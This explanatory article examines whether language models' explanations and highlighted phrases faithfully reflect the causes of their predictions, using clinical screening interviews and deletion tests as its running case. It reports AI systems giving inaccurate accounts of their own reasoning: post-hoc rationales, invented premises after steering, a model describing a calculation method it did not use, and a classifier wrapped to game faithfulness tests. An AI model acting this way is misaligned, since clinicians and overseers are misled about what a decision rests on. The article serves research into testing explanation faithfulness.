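# Whether language models' explanations and highlighted phrases reflect the evidence behind their predictions

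## What a faithful explanation is and how models produce highlights

A language model is a program that continues text. With suitable instructions it can also classify text, such as by labelling a film review positive or negative, or an interview transcript "refer" or "no referral". Most language models can also explain the label in a few sentences, often with the phrases of the input that supposedly decided it. The explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's output. Whether it does is an old problem in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. The problem matters in health screening, where researchers are trying language models on speech and writing to find signs of depression, anxiety, suicide risk and dementia. A clinician may read the explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin,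 Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an unfaithful explanation can lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds.

### An invented screening case

An interviewer asks a woman how the past month has gone. She answers, "I'm awake by four most mornings. I gave up the choir, I just don't enjoy it now. Work is all right, but I'm worn out by noon." The interviewer asks, "Do you still go to therapy now?" She replies that she stopped in the spring. A language model receives the transcript and outputs "refer". It highlights "awake by four most mornings", "don't enjoy it now" and "worn out by noon", and adds a reason: "The speaker describes early waking, loss of interest and fatigue. Together these suggest possible depression, so a clinician should see her."

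Suppose a diagnostic interview a week later finds depression, so the referral is correct. The highlighted phrases are grounded, meaning that they occur word for word in the transcript, which a text search can confirm. A clinician would very likely have chosen the same phrases, since all three describe familiar symptoms of depression. This makes them plausible. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches the reasons people would give, and it can be measured by comparing the phrases with clinicians' own highlights. Faithfulness is whether the phrases drove the model's output, which can't be determined from the other three properties.

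Suppose the interviewer's question about therapy caused the model to output "refer". Removing that question would have changed the output to "no referral", while removing the three highlighted phrases would have left it unchanged. The referral is then correct and the highlights are grounded and plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful. The same model would make mistakes with other patients. It would refer a man who once had therapy for a fear of flying and highlight some phrases in which he sounds tired, but it would not refer a severely depressed man who has never seen a therapist.

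If the model had highlighted the therapy question, the highlight would have been faithful and grounded, but few clinicians would have found it convincing. A wrong prediction can also have a faithful explanation, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*. For example, a model might wrongly refer the parent of a newborn because of exhaustion, and correctly give exhaustion as the reason.

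The therapy question is based on a real case. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained depression classifiers on interviews in which an animated figure called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, chose from 191 stock prompts. One classifier, a graph network, saw only Ellie's side and reached an F1 score of 0.88 on the evaluation interviews (F1 combines precision and recall; 1 is perfect). The same design scored 0.85 from the participants' answers. Ellie asked follow-up questions, such as how long ago the person was diagnosed, after an affirmative answer, so their presence alone revealed the label. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same pattern in two other collections, and "Do you still go to therapy now?" was among the prompts their classifier relied on. On Italian interviews, a text classifier called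 Longformer scored 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participants'. On the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, however, Longformer scored lower from the questions (0.53) than from the answers (0.68). These were small classifiers trained on the interviews, and they did not write explanations. The results show that a transcript can contain such a giveaway, but not whether a prompted language model would use it.

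Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) largely popularized the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They credit earlier authors with the terms and complain that much research confuses the two. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

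### How the label and the highlights come about

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that ends the text. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) writes this process as a function $x_g = g(x_c)$ from the context words to the generated words. In screening, the context contains the instructions and the transcript, and the model generates both the label "Refer" and the explanation as continuations of that context. No separate component records why the model produced the label and supplies that record when the model generates the explanation.

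In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) used a set-up much like the invented one. They gave transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences to LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, all weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Each prompt asked about one condition and requested a short clinical rationale (the stated reasons for a prediction), followed by "Yes" or "No". They also analysed the wording of GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales, but warned readers not to take the patterns as direct evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

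A model can produce highlights itself when asked. Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT either for the most important words of a film review or for a score between −1 and 1 for every word. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", the model gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else. ChatGPT generated these scores token by token, as it would any other text, rather than measuring them.

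An attribution method computes highlights from outside the model's own words. The simplest, occlusion, deletes one word at a time and records how far the model's score for its label falls:

$$a_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score on the full text and $s(x_{\setminus i})$ is the score without word $i$. The words with the largest $a_i$ become the highlights. LIME deletes several words at once, in many combinations, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over combinations of other words. Gradient methods estimate how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in each word's numerical representation. They require access to the model's internals, so Huang and colleagues could not use them on ChatGPT.

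Computed highlights also have limitations. Scores for single words miss words that matter only in combination, such as "don't" and "enjoy". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that score pairs of words or of longer phrases instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some have proved insensitive to the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Even a good attribution method shows which parts of the input matter, but not how the model uses them. In the invented case, it would rank the therapy question highest without showing whether the model treats the question as a sign of past illness or only as a marker of a certain kind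 of interview.

Free-text reasons can draw on things that are not in the transcript, such as the fact that early waking is a symptom of depression. This makes them easier to follow than bare highlights but harder to test, because nobody can delete such a reason from the transcript to see whether the prediction changes. When the model that made the prediction also writes the reasons, the result is a self-explanation. A service could instead have a second model write the reasons from the transcript and the label, without access to the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss an early version, a text generator trained on explanations written by people, and find that its explanations are mainly plausible, with no guarantee of faithfulness. It is better to give the second model the output of an attribution method to put into words, though Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that the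 model may leave out parts of the result, read too much into it or invent causes.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Sun sets out the two basic orders as formulas, with $x$ for the input, $\hat{y}$ for the label and $z$ for the explanation. A model that answers first generates the label from the input alone, and then the explanation from both:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

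An explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it. The explanation may still describe the cause of the label correctly, but the model is generating text that plausibly follows a transcript and the label "refer". A list of symptoms would be plausible there regardless of what produced the label.

A model that explains first generates $z$ from $x$, and then the label from both:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

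Zhu and colleagues used this order, and a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, follows it too. When the explanation comes first, it can affect the label, but it doesn't have to. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the final answers of five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models from their internal activity just before the reasoning began. When the question was whether a social interaction was acceptable, a simple classifier predicted the answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99 (0.5 is chance). On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models more, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer, the models often switched to it and sometimes invented premises to match, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball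 player. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar rationalising in reasoning models that decide whether to call an outside tool.

The split between easy and hard questions recurs in larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity early in the reasoning when the question mainly required recall. On graduate-level science questions, the written reasoning and the internal answer developed more closely together. None of these experiments involved screening. Judging a transcript seems closer to judging whether someone behaved acceptably than to solving a deduction puzzle, which would weaken the case for explaining first, but this is a guess.

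Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the written text directly by corrupting one step of a correct chain of thought, cutting everything after it and making the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and in 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. So on easy tasks, the text often had little effect on the answer. Jia and Mu limit their claim to whether the reasoning constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

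In the invented case, suppose that the model writes its two sentences first and that the words about early waking really do change the label to "refer". The therapy question may still have led the model to list symptoms instead of writing that work is all right. The stated reason would then be a real cause of the label, but the explanation would omit the question's influence. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that requesting an explanation can also change the prediction, so the service may receive an explanation for a different decision from the one the model would have made without the request.

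### Why nobody can look up the true reasons

Developers can read every number inside a model they own, but they can't find a list of reasons there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to recover some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasons. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a path that estimated the sum with another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and researchers needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, while Ellie's interviews average more than 2,000 tokens. Tools have advanced since 2025, but Barez and colleagues still describe such analyses as often incomplete and slow to scale. They say an analysis may identify one path that contributes to an output and miss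 the others.

A model's own explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached a prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model generates a self-explanation by the same process as the prediction, without information about that process. Experimental results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, which it did more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that models' judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines, a simple classifier given only the encoded words of the question does as well as the model reporting on itself. People also misreport their reasons.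 In Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

A panel of clinicians cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) supports their point for three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The phrases that the models extracted agreed well with human judgement, but were not guaranteed to fully describe the decision.

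The remaining option is to treat a highlight as a claim about the model and test it by changing the input or the model and watching the output. A highlight can pass one such test and fail another. Suppose that the screening model does respond to symptoms after all, and that the woman has also mentioned crying and a poor appetite. Deleting the three highlighted phrases might leave "refer" in place because other symptoms remain, while a transcript cut down to those three phrases might also produce "refer". The phrases would then be sufficient for the output but not necessary. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which claim to check, so the choice has to depend on the intended use. Because every explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input, Jacovi and Goldberg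 would ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, instead of demanding a yes or no.

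## How deletion tests work and where they mislead

If a model relied on the phrases it highlighted, deleting them should make it less confident in its prediction. Deletion tests check this by running the same model on altered versions of the text. The two standard scores come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer.

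### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The tester first records the score $s(x)$, usually a probability, that the model gives its predicted class on the full text $x$. The tester then runs the model without the highlights $r$, and again on the highlights alone. Each time, the tester records the score for the original class, even if the model now prefers another:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

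High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the highlights. Low sufficiency means that the highlights are enough to produce it, so here a lower number is better. Suppose that a screening model outputs "refer" for a long interview and highlights three phrases:

| Text given to the model | Score for "refer" | Fall from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 0.80 | |
| Highlights deleted | 0.74 | 0.06 (comprehensiveness) |
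| Highlights alone | 0.78 | 0.02 (sufficiency) |
| Equally long random phrases deleted | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The three phrases are enough for the prediction, because the model is almost as confident when given only those phrases. But they are hardly needed, because the rest of the interview supports "refer" nearly as well. Deleting them lowers the score by 0.06, only 1.2 times the 0.05 drop from deleting random phrases. If the interviewer's question about therapy had caused the "refer" prediction instead, comprehensiveness would again be close to zero, but the highlights alone might score only 0.30, which gives a sufficiency of 0.50.

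Sufficiency can also look good for a bad reason, since some models lean towards "refer" whatever they read. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore also run the model on an empty text, $\emptyset$, and calculate how much of the prediction the highlights preserve:

$$\frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

The full interview scores 0.80 and the three phrases alone score 0.78, so sufficiency is 0.02 regardless of how an empty interview scores. If an empty interview scores 0.50, the phrases preserve 0.28 of the 0.30 that the full interview adds, or 93%. If it scores 0.76, they preserve 0.02 of 0.04, or half.

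Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the highlights, which is odd if they were the reason for its prediction. Negative sufficiency is less strange, because deleting everything else also deletes evidence against a referral, such as "Work is all right". Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that the original confidence limits both scores. A model that starts at 0.80 can lose at most 0.80 and gain at most 0.20, so raw scores from models with different confidence aren't directly comparable. The scores also depend on how much text is highlighted, so for methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results of deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

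Screening researchers use similar measures under other names. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia, defines a deletion score as the fall in the predicted probability of dementia after masking the most important words. Its insertion score starts from that masked text and restores the same words. Taken literally, this recreates the original text, so the two scores would be equal. To test whether the words are enough by themselves, the tester would have to start from a fully masked text and restore only those words.

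### Redundant evidence

Suppose a simple rule refers anyone who mentions early waking or loss of interest, with a score of 1 for "refer" and 0 otherwise. A woman mentions both, in the phrases "awake by four most mornings" and "don't enjoy it now". Deleting either phrase alone leaves the score at 1, because the other still triggers the rule. Deleting both changes the score to 0.

An explanation that highlights only the early waking then has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as an irrelevant phrase, and a sufficiency of 0, the best score this rule allows. Occlusion would therefore score both phrases zero and highlight neither. A Shapley method would give each phrase half the credit.

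Low comprehensiveness doesn't by itself show that an explanation is unfaithful. To check whether it is, the tester has to delete phrases in groups, and the number of groups grows quickly with the number of phrases. Ten phrases allow 1,024 combinations. Redundancy is probably common in screening interviews, since someone who is depressed may describe the same trouble in several answers. Any short list of highlights would then have low comprehensiveness, even if the model did rely on the highlighted phrases.

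### The random-deletion control

Deleting almost anything can lower a model's score, so a drop is hard to interpret without knowing how much a random deletion of the same length lowers it. DeYoung and colleagues reported this random baseline, averaged over ten runs. One of their classifiers used BERT, a small language model, to check claims against source texts. Highlights taken from its attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each word, had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words and 0.212 for highlights from LIME, so the test can separate some highlights from random ones.

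An average still doesn't show how much the effects of random deletions vary. In the screening example, suppose fifty random deletions lowered the score by between 0.01 and 0.12. The 0.06 drop from deleting the highlights would then be unremarkable. If all fifty drops were between 0.045 and 0.055, deleting the highlights would lower the score more than any of the random deletions, though the difference would still be tiny.

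Basu and Chakraborty draw fifty random sets of words and count how often the highlights do better. They illustrate this with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model scores 0.78 for positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72. If these two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, their win rate is 92%. The probability of doing this well by luck is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}$$

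With four such sets, $p$ is 5/51, or about 0.10. Even a 92% win rate on a single text is therefore weak evidence, and a convincing test needs many texts.

Comparing the chosen text with random text can reverse the verdict of a deletion test. Basu and Chakraborty tested steps of models' written reasoning, instead of words in the input, in 120 set-ups with ten models, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3. They compared raw scores with win rates, which measure how often the chosen steps beat random ones. A raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 counted as good, as did a win rate above 55%. The two verdicts on comprehensiveness differed in 53 set-ups, and in 49 of these only the raw score was good. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judging film reviews, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

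The result also depends on how the random phrases are chosen. Highlights consist mostly of content words, so deleting them could change the prediction more than deleting a random sample full of "the" and "and", even if they weren't the model's reasons. A stricter control for an interview would draw whole phrases of similar length from the same person's answers.

### Texts that nobody would write

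Cutting the three highlights from the invented answer leaves "I'm. I gave up the choir, I just. Work is all right, but I'm." Few patients talk like this, and the model may react to the broken sentences as well as to the missing symptoms. The problem could be worse in dementia screening, because halting speech may itself look like a symptom. Deletion could raise the dementia score even if the deleted words had supported that diagnosis.

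*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why such texts distort both scores. In its example, a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words. The tester measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask, a placeholder for missing text, and comparing the classifier's score for the word with its score for the mask. The classifier never saw the mask while learning sentiment, so its score for the mask depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start training, and this affects the measured importance of every word.

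Hase and colleagues reject the common complaint that nobody can tell whether a score fell because the deletion removed information or because it left strange text. They argue that, for a given trained model, the deletion lowered the score and there are no further causes to separate. They object instead that people expect the result to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence, when it only partly does.

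One remedy is to train the model on both complete texts and texts with words randomly removed. This lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, it also lowered the comprehensiveness of LIME's highlights from 0.82 to 0.75 and worsened their sufficiency from 0.20 to 0.27. A screening service that rents a model often can't retrain it this way. If the service retrains a copy just for the test, the results apply to the copy, not to the model used with patients.

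Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's scores on deletion tests can rise sharply while its predictions and highlights for full reviews stay the same. They wrapped a BERT classifier of film reviews in a program that recognised whether it had received a full review, highlights alone or a review without its highlights. For full reviews, the program returned the classifier's answer. For the other two, it set the confidence to whatever would improve the test score. The comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and even random highlights reached 0.65. Ordinary language models contain no such program, but a developer who trained a model to do well on these tests might produce something similar by accident.

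### Cutting, masking or replacing words

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random words from texts for BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Accuracy usually fell least when they replaced the words with a mask or blocked the model's attention to them. Cutting the words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more.

This advice doesn't apply to every language model. BERT learned to handle masks during its original training, but models that continue text generally did not. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews, attention-based highlights beat random words about 60% of the time when the words were cut, but only 13% of the time when they were masked. Blocking attention is also possible in such models, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it because cutting shifts the positions of the remaining words. But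 blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that sell the use of a model don't provide.

A third option is to replace the unwanted words with words from other texts, leaving out any that would reveal the label. Basu and Chakraborty compared this with cutting in seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the top 20% of words. For Llama 3.2 on the sentence-pair task, attention-based highlights beat random words 86% of the time with cutting and 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's highlights beat random words more often with replacement (92%) than with cutting (71%), probably because a long review doesn't read much like a review after four fifths of it is cut. For Qwen 2.5 on the sentence pairs, the figure was about 77% with both methods.

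The choice of method changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two methods and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also advises comparing explanations only under identical edits. Replacement can mislead in an interview because changing "awake by four most mornings" to "fine most mornings" removes a symptom but also adds evidence of health.

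### Random variation and missing scores

Language models can give different answers to the same input, because software usually picks each token partly at random. If the model writes its reasons before the label, the tester has to let it write new reasons after each deletion. Otherwise, the model could take the deleted symptoms from its old reasons.

If a service returns only a label, the tester can run each version many times and use the share of "refer" answers as the score. If the model outputs "refer" in 80 of 100 runs on the full interview and 74 of 100 without the highlights, the difference is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be noise. About 900 runs of each version would reduce the standard error to 0.02. Distinguishing the score without the highlights (0.74) from the score without the random phrases (0.75) would take about 15,000 runs of each, which would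 reduce the standard error to 0.005. Testing many interviews is a better use of the effort, since the results need to apply to patients in general.

With a single run per version, the tester sees only whether the label flips. If the model outputs "refer" whenever the score exceeds 0.5, a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 leaves the label unchanged, while a smaller fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) records flips while removing words in steps of 5%. This gives a finer picture than a single deletion but still doesn't measure how far the score moves.

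Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, measured how much information label-only tests lose. They altered facts stored in models so that they knew which of two explanations should be faithful. For example, they made the singer Rihanna a researcher in one model and a lawyer in another. Both models should answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons, and a good test gives the matching reason a higher score. They ran four tests on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, each of which tampers with a chain of thought. The label-only versions picked the right explanation in 0.4% to 28% of cases, depending on the test and task, and the versions based on scores did so in 43% to 82%. Most of the label-only failures must be ties, in which both explanations received the same verdict. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which the study did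 not test, lose the same kind of information when only a label is available.

### When the two scores disagree

Even with exact scores and natural texts, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with an artificial model that has four input features. With its scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full input scores 1, and two explanations compare as follows:

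| Highlighted features | Score from these alone | Score from the other two | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score highest on sufficiency because they support the prediction slightly better by themselves. Features 3 and 4 score highest on comprehensiveness because the model can barely make the prediction without them. The two measures favor different pairs even though the model behaves normally, in that adding a feature never lowers its score. A third explanation correctly gives the drop in score when each feature is removed separately, so it is perfect on infidelity, which compares predicted with actual changes. But its two top features, 1 and 2, do worst on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

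A highlighted phrase can mean that the prediction depends on the phrase or that the phrase is enough for the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues would justify choosing between such meanings on three grounds: the explanation's form and what it is meant to explain, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for refusal by comparing the applicant with an approved one and using a Shapley method to divide the difference in their scores among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone who was only just approved. The notice explains why the lender didn't approve the loan and should show applicants where they fell short, and an official example compares applicants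 with people at or slightly above the passing score.

They find no such agreement about factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting an error in either of the first two factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either named factor would. Dividing the points avoids counting the same effect twice, but it can hide the correction that would help most. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether to divide the points.

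The same reasoning can also apply to screening. A clinician who wants to know whether a referral rests on symptoms needs to know what the prediction depends on, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant score. If a reviewer reads the highlights instead of the interview, sufficiency matters more, because the highlights have to stand in for the whole text. Both uses still require a check for redundancy.

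### The argument that these tests do not suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their position paper of July 2026 that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They reject three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests, saying that none holds for language models. The first is that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a language model can give different predictions and explanations for the same input. The second is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a model's output. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, but a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still report a sentiment after the tester removes every word that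 expresses one.

They also warn that altering a text can make a model refuse to answer, and that synthetic texts may contain patterns that let a model pass the test without revealing its reasons.

These problems are real, but better tests can address most of them. Repeated runs account for random variation. Random deletions that disturb the text about as much as deleting the highlights show how sensitive the model is to small changes. The tester can count refusals separately instead of treating them as changed predictions. These problems affect highlights from LIME or any other attribution method as well as self-explanations, because the test runs the same model on the same altered texts.

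The point about ignored input even supports deletion testing. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if an explanation names certain words and the prediction stays the same without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. This slightly overstates the case, because redundant evidence could also have preserved the prediction. But if the tester removes every mention of a symptom from the interview and the model still outputs "refer" with the same confidence, an explanation based on that symptom is hard to defend.

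Their paper contains no experiments, but Zaman and Srivastava provide some evidence for its pessimistic view. None of the seven tests they tried on Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 beat chance on every task with both models. However, some of their alterations to the models' knowledge worked poorly, which would make any test look worse, and they didn't test deletion of highlights. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a 2026 study, used a kind of test that doesn't depend on broken texts and found more encouraging results. Self-explanations helped to predict the behaviour of 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families.

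Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A screening service that accepts this view still has to check whether its explanations are faithful, and deletion with proper controls is one of the few methods it can use without access to the model's internals.

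## What deletion tests have found

Deleting the phrases that a language model gives as its evidence often changes its prediction, but so does deleting other phrases. In a recent test on forecasts about clinical trials, deleting the models' own evidence had 1.2 to 1.4 times the effect of deleting random text on one task and 1.8 times on another. Earlier studies mostly did not compare against deleting random text, but they found that people who know nothing about a model can often choose highlights that do as well as the model's own.

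### Early tests on film reviews and other short texts

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. They compared the importance scores that it wrote for each word with scores from occlusion and LIME:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness, explaining first | Sufficiency, explaining first | Comprehensiveness, answering first | Sufficiency, answering first |
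|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's own word-importance scores did about as well as LIME's and required far less computation, since LIME needed an average of 183 altered versions of each sentence. But the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. When very different highlights get similar results, the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish good highlights from bad ones.

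Huang and colleagues found signs of this. ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available to them, so they used the confidence score it wrote, usually a round number. Deleting a single word left this score unchanged for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained first and for 54.5% when it answered first. In one case, they cut "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" down to "One of the, movies", and the score fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. The study also had no random control.

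ChatGPT seemed to be partly imitating the example scores it was given. The researchers gave it example reviews with made-up scores, including 0.825 for "great", and ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new review. Asking for explanations lowered its accuracy from 92% to 88% when it answered first and to 85% when it explained first.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided confidence numbers by letting the model answer "unknown". They tested three kinds of self-explanation:

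- **Important words.** The model listed the words without which nobody could classify the text. The researchers replaced these words with "[REDACTED]".
- **Redaction.** The model blacked out the important words itself.
- **Counterfactual.** The model edited the text so that its own answer would change.

They then gave the altered text to the same model in a new chat, where it couldn't see its earlier answers. The first two kinds of explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text, and the counterfactual passed if the answer changed as requested. Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) classified film reviews, answered questions about very simple stories and longer ones, and judged whether one text implied another.

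No model was good at everything. The larger Llama 2's counterfactuals worked only on film reviews, while its lists of important words worked only on the simple stories and the text pairs. Mistral was far better than the others at listing the words that decided its prediction for a film review. The larger Falcon was best at redacting film reviews and the longer stories, but its counterfactuals never did well.

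Prompt wording doesn't seem to explain these differences. For the larger Llama 2, results hardly changed when the researchers reworded their requests, or even when they asked how "a human" would classify the text instead of "you". The task explains some of them. In the simple stories, only two words matter, a person and a place, so a complete list is easy to write. Larger models generally did better, but the larger Falcon was worse than the smaller one at redacting the simple stories, which surprised the researchers.

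Some of the variation probably comes from the tests themselves. A long review may repeat its verdict ten times, so a short list of important words can fail the test even if it is accurate. A model that readily answers "unknown" will also pass more often than one that always guesses. Random redactions would have revealed this second problem, but the study didn't include any.

The counterfactual test is much easier to pass on film reviews than on stories. In one example, a reviewer called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful, and the researchers asked the larger Llama 2 to make the review positive with as few edits as possible. The model wrote an entirely new review praising the film and then classified it as positive, so the explanation passed, although the rewrite didn't show which words had made the original negative. For a story, the model has to change a particular fact so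 that a specified different answer becomes correct. The same model could therefore pass on reviews and fail on stories even if it is equally good at identifying the reasons for its predictions in both.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. A more practical lesson is that a model's good result on film reviews doesn't predict how well it will do on interviews.

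### Highlights chosen by people

If a model's highlights pass a deletion test, they may reflect the evidence behind its prediction, or they may be the words that anyone would pick. Comparing them with highlights chosen by people helps to separate these possibilities, because the people have no access to the model.

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues extended their experiments from *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024). The 2024 experiments used Gemma (2 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) to sort 200 food recall titles by hazard and 200 film review snippets by sentiment. The researchers masked each text a fifth at a time, starting with the words that an explanation ranked highest, and then repeated the process starting with the lowest. If the highlights are faithful, the label should change early when the highest-ranked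 words are masked first and late when the lowest-ranked words are masked first.

On food recalls, the models' own highlights and those of human experts were among the most faithful. On film reviews, human highlights and the models' counterfactuals were the most faithful for the two larger models. The researchers argue that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate human judgment, and that a model's highlights are its best guess at an explanation, based on its training data.

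Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, similarly found that highlights from people, from the models themselves and from an attribution method were about equally faithful. They tested four models on classifying sentiment and detecting signs of forced labour, masking the highlighted words and using random masking as a baseline.

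These results show that a model can pass the test without self-knowledge. They don't prove that the models were only imitating people, since a model that could report its reasons would also do well when its reasons match ours. The distinction matters for screening because imitation fails when a model relies on something that clinicians would ignore, such as the interviewer's question about therapy.

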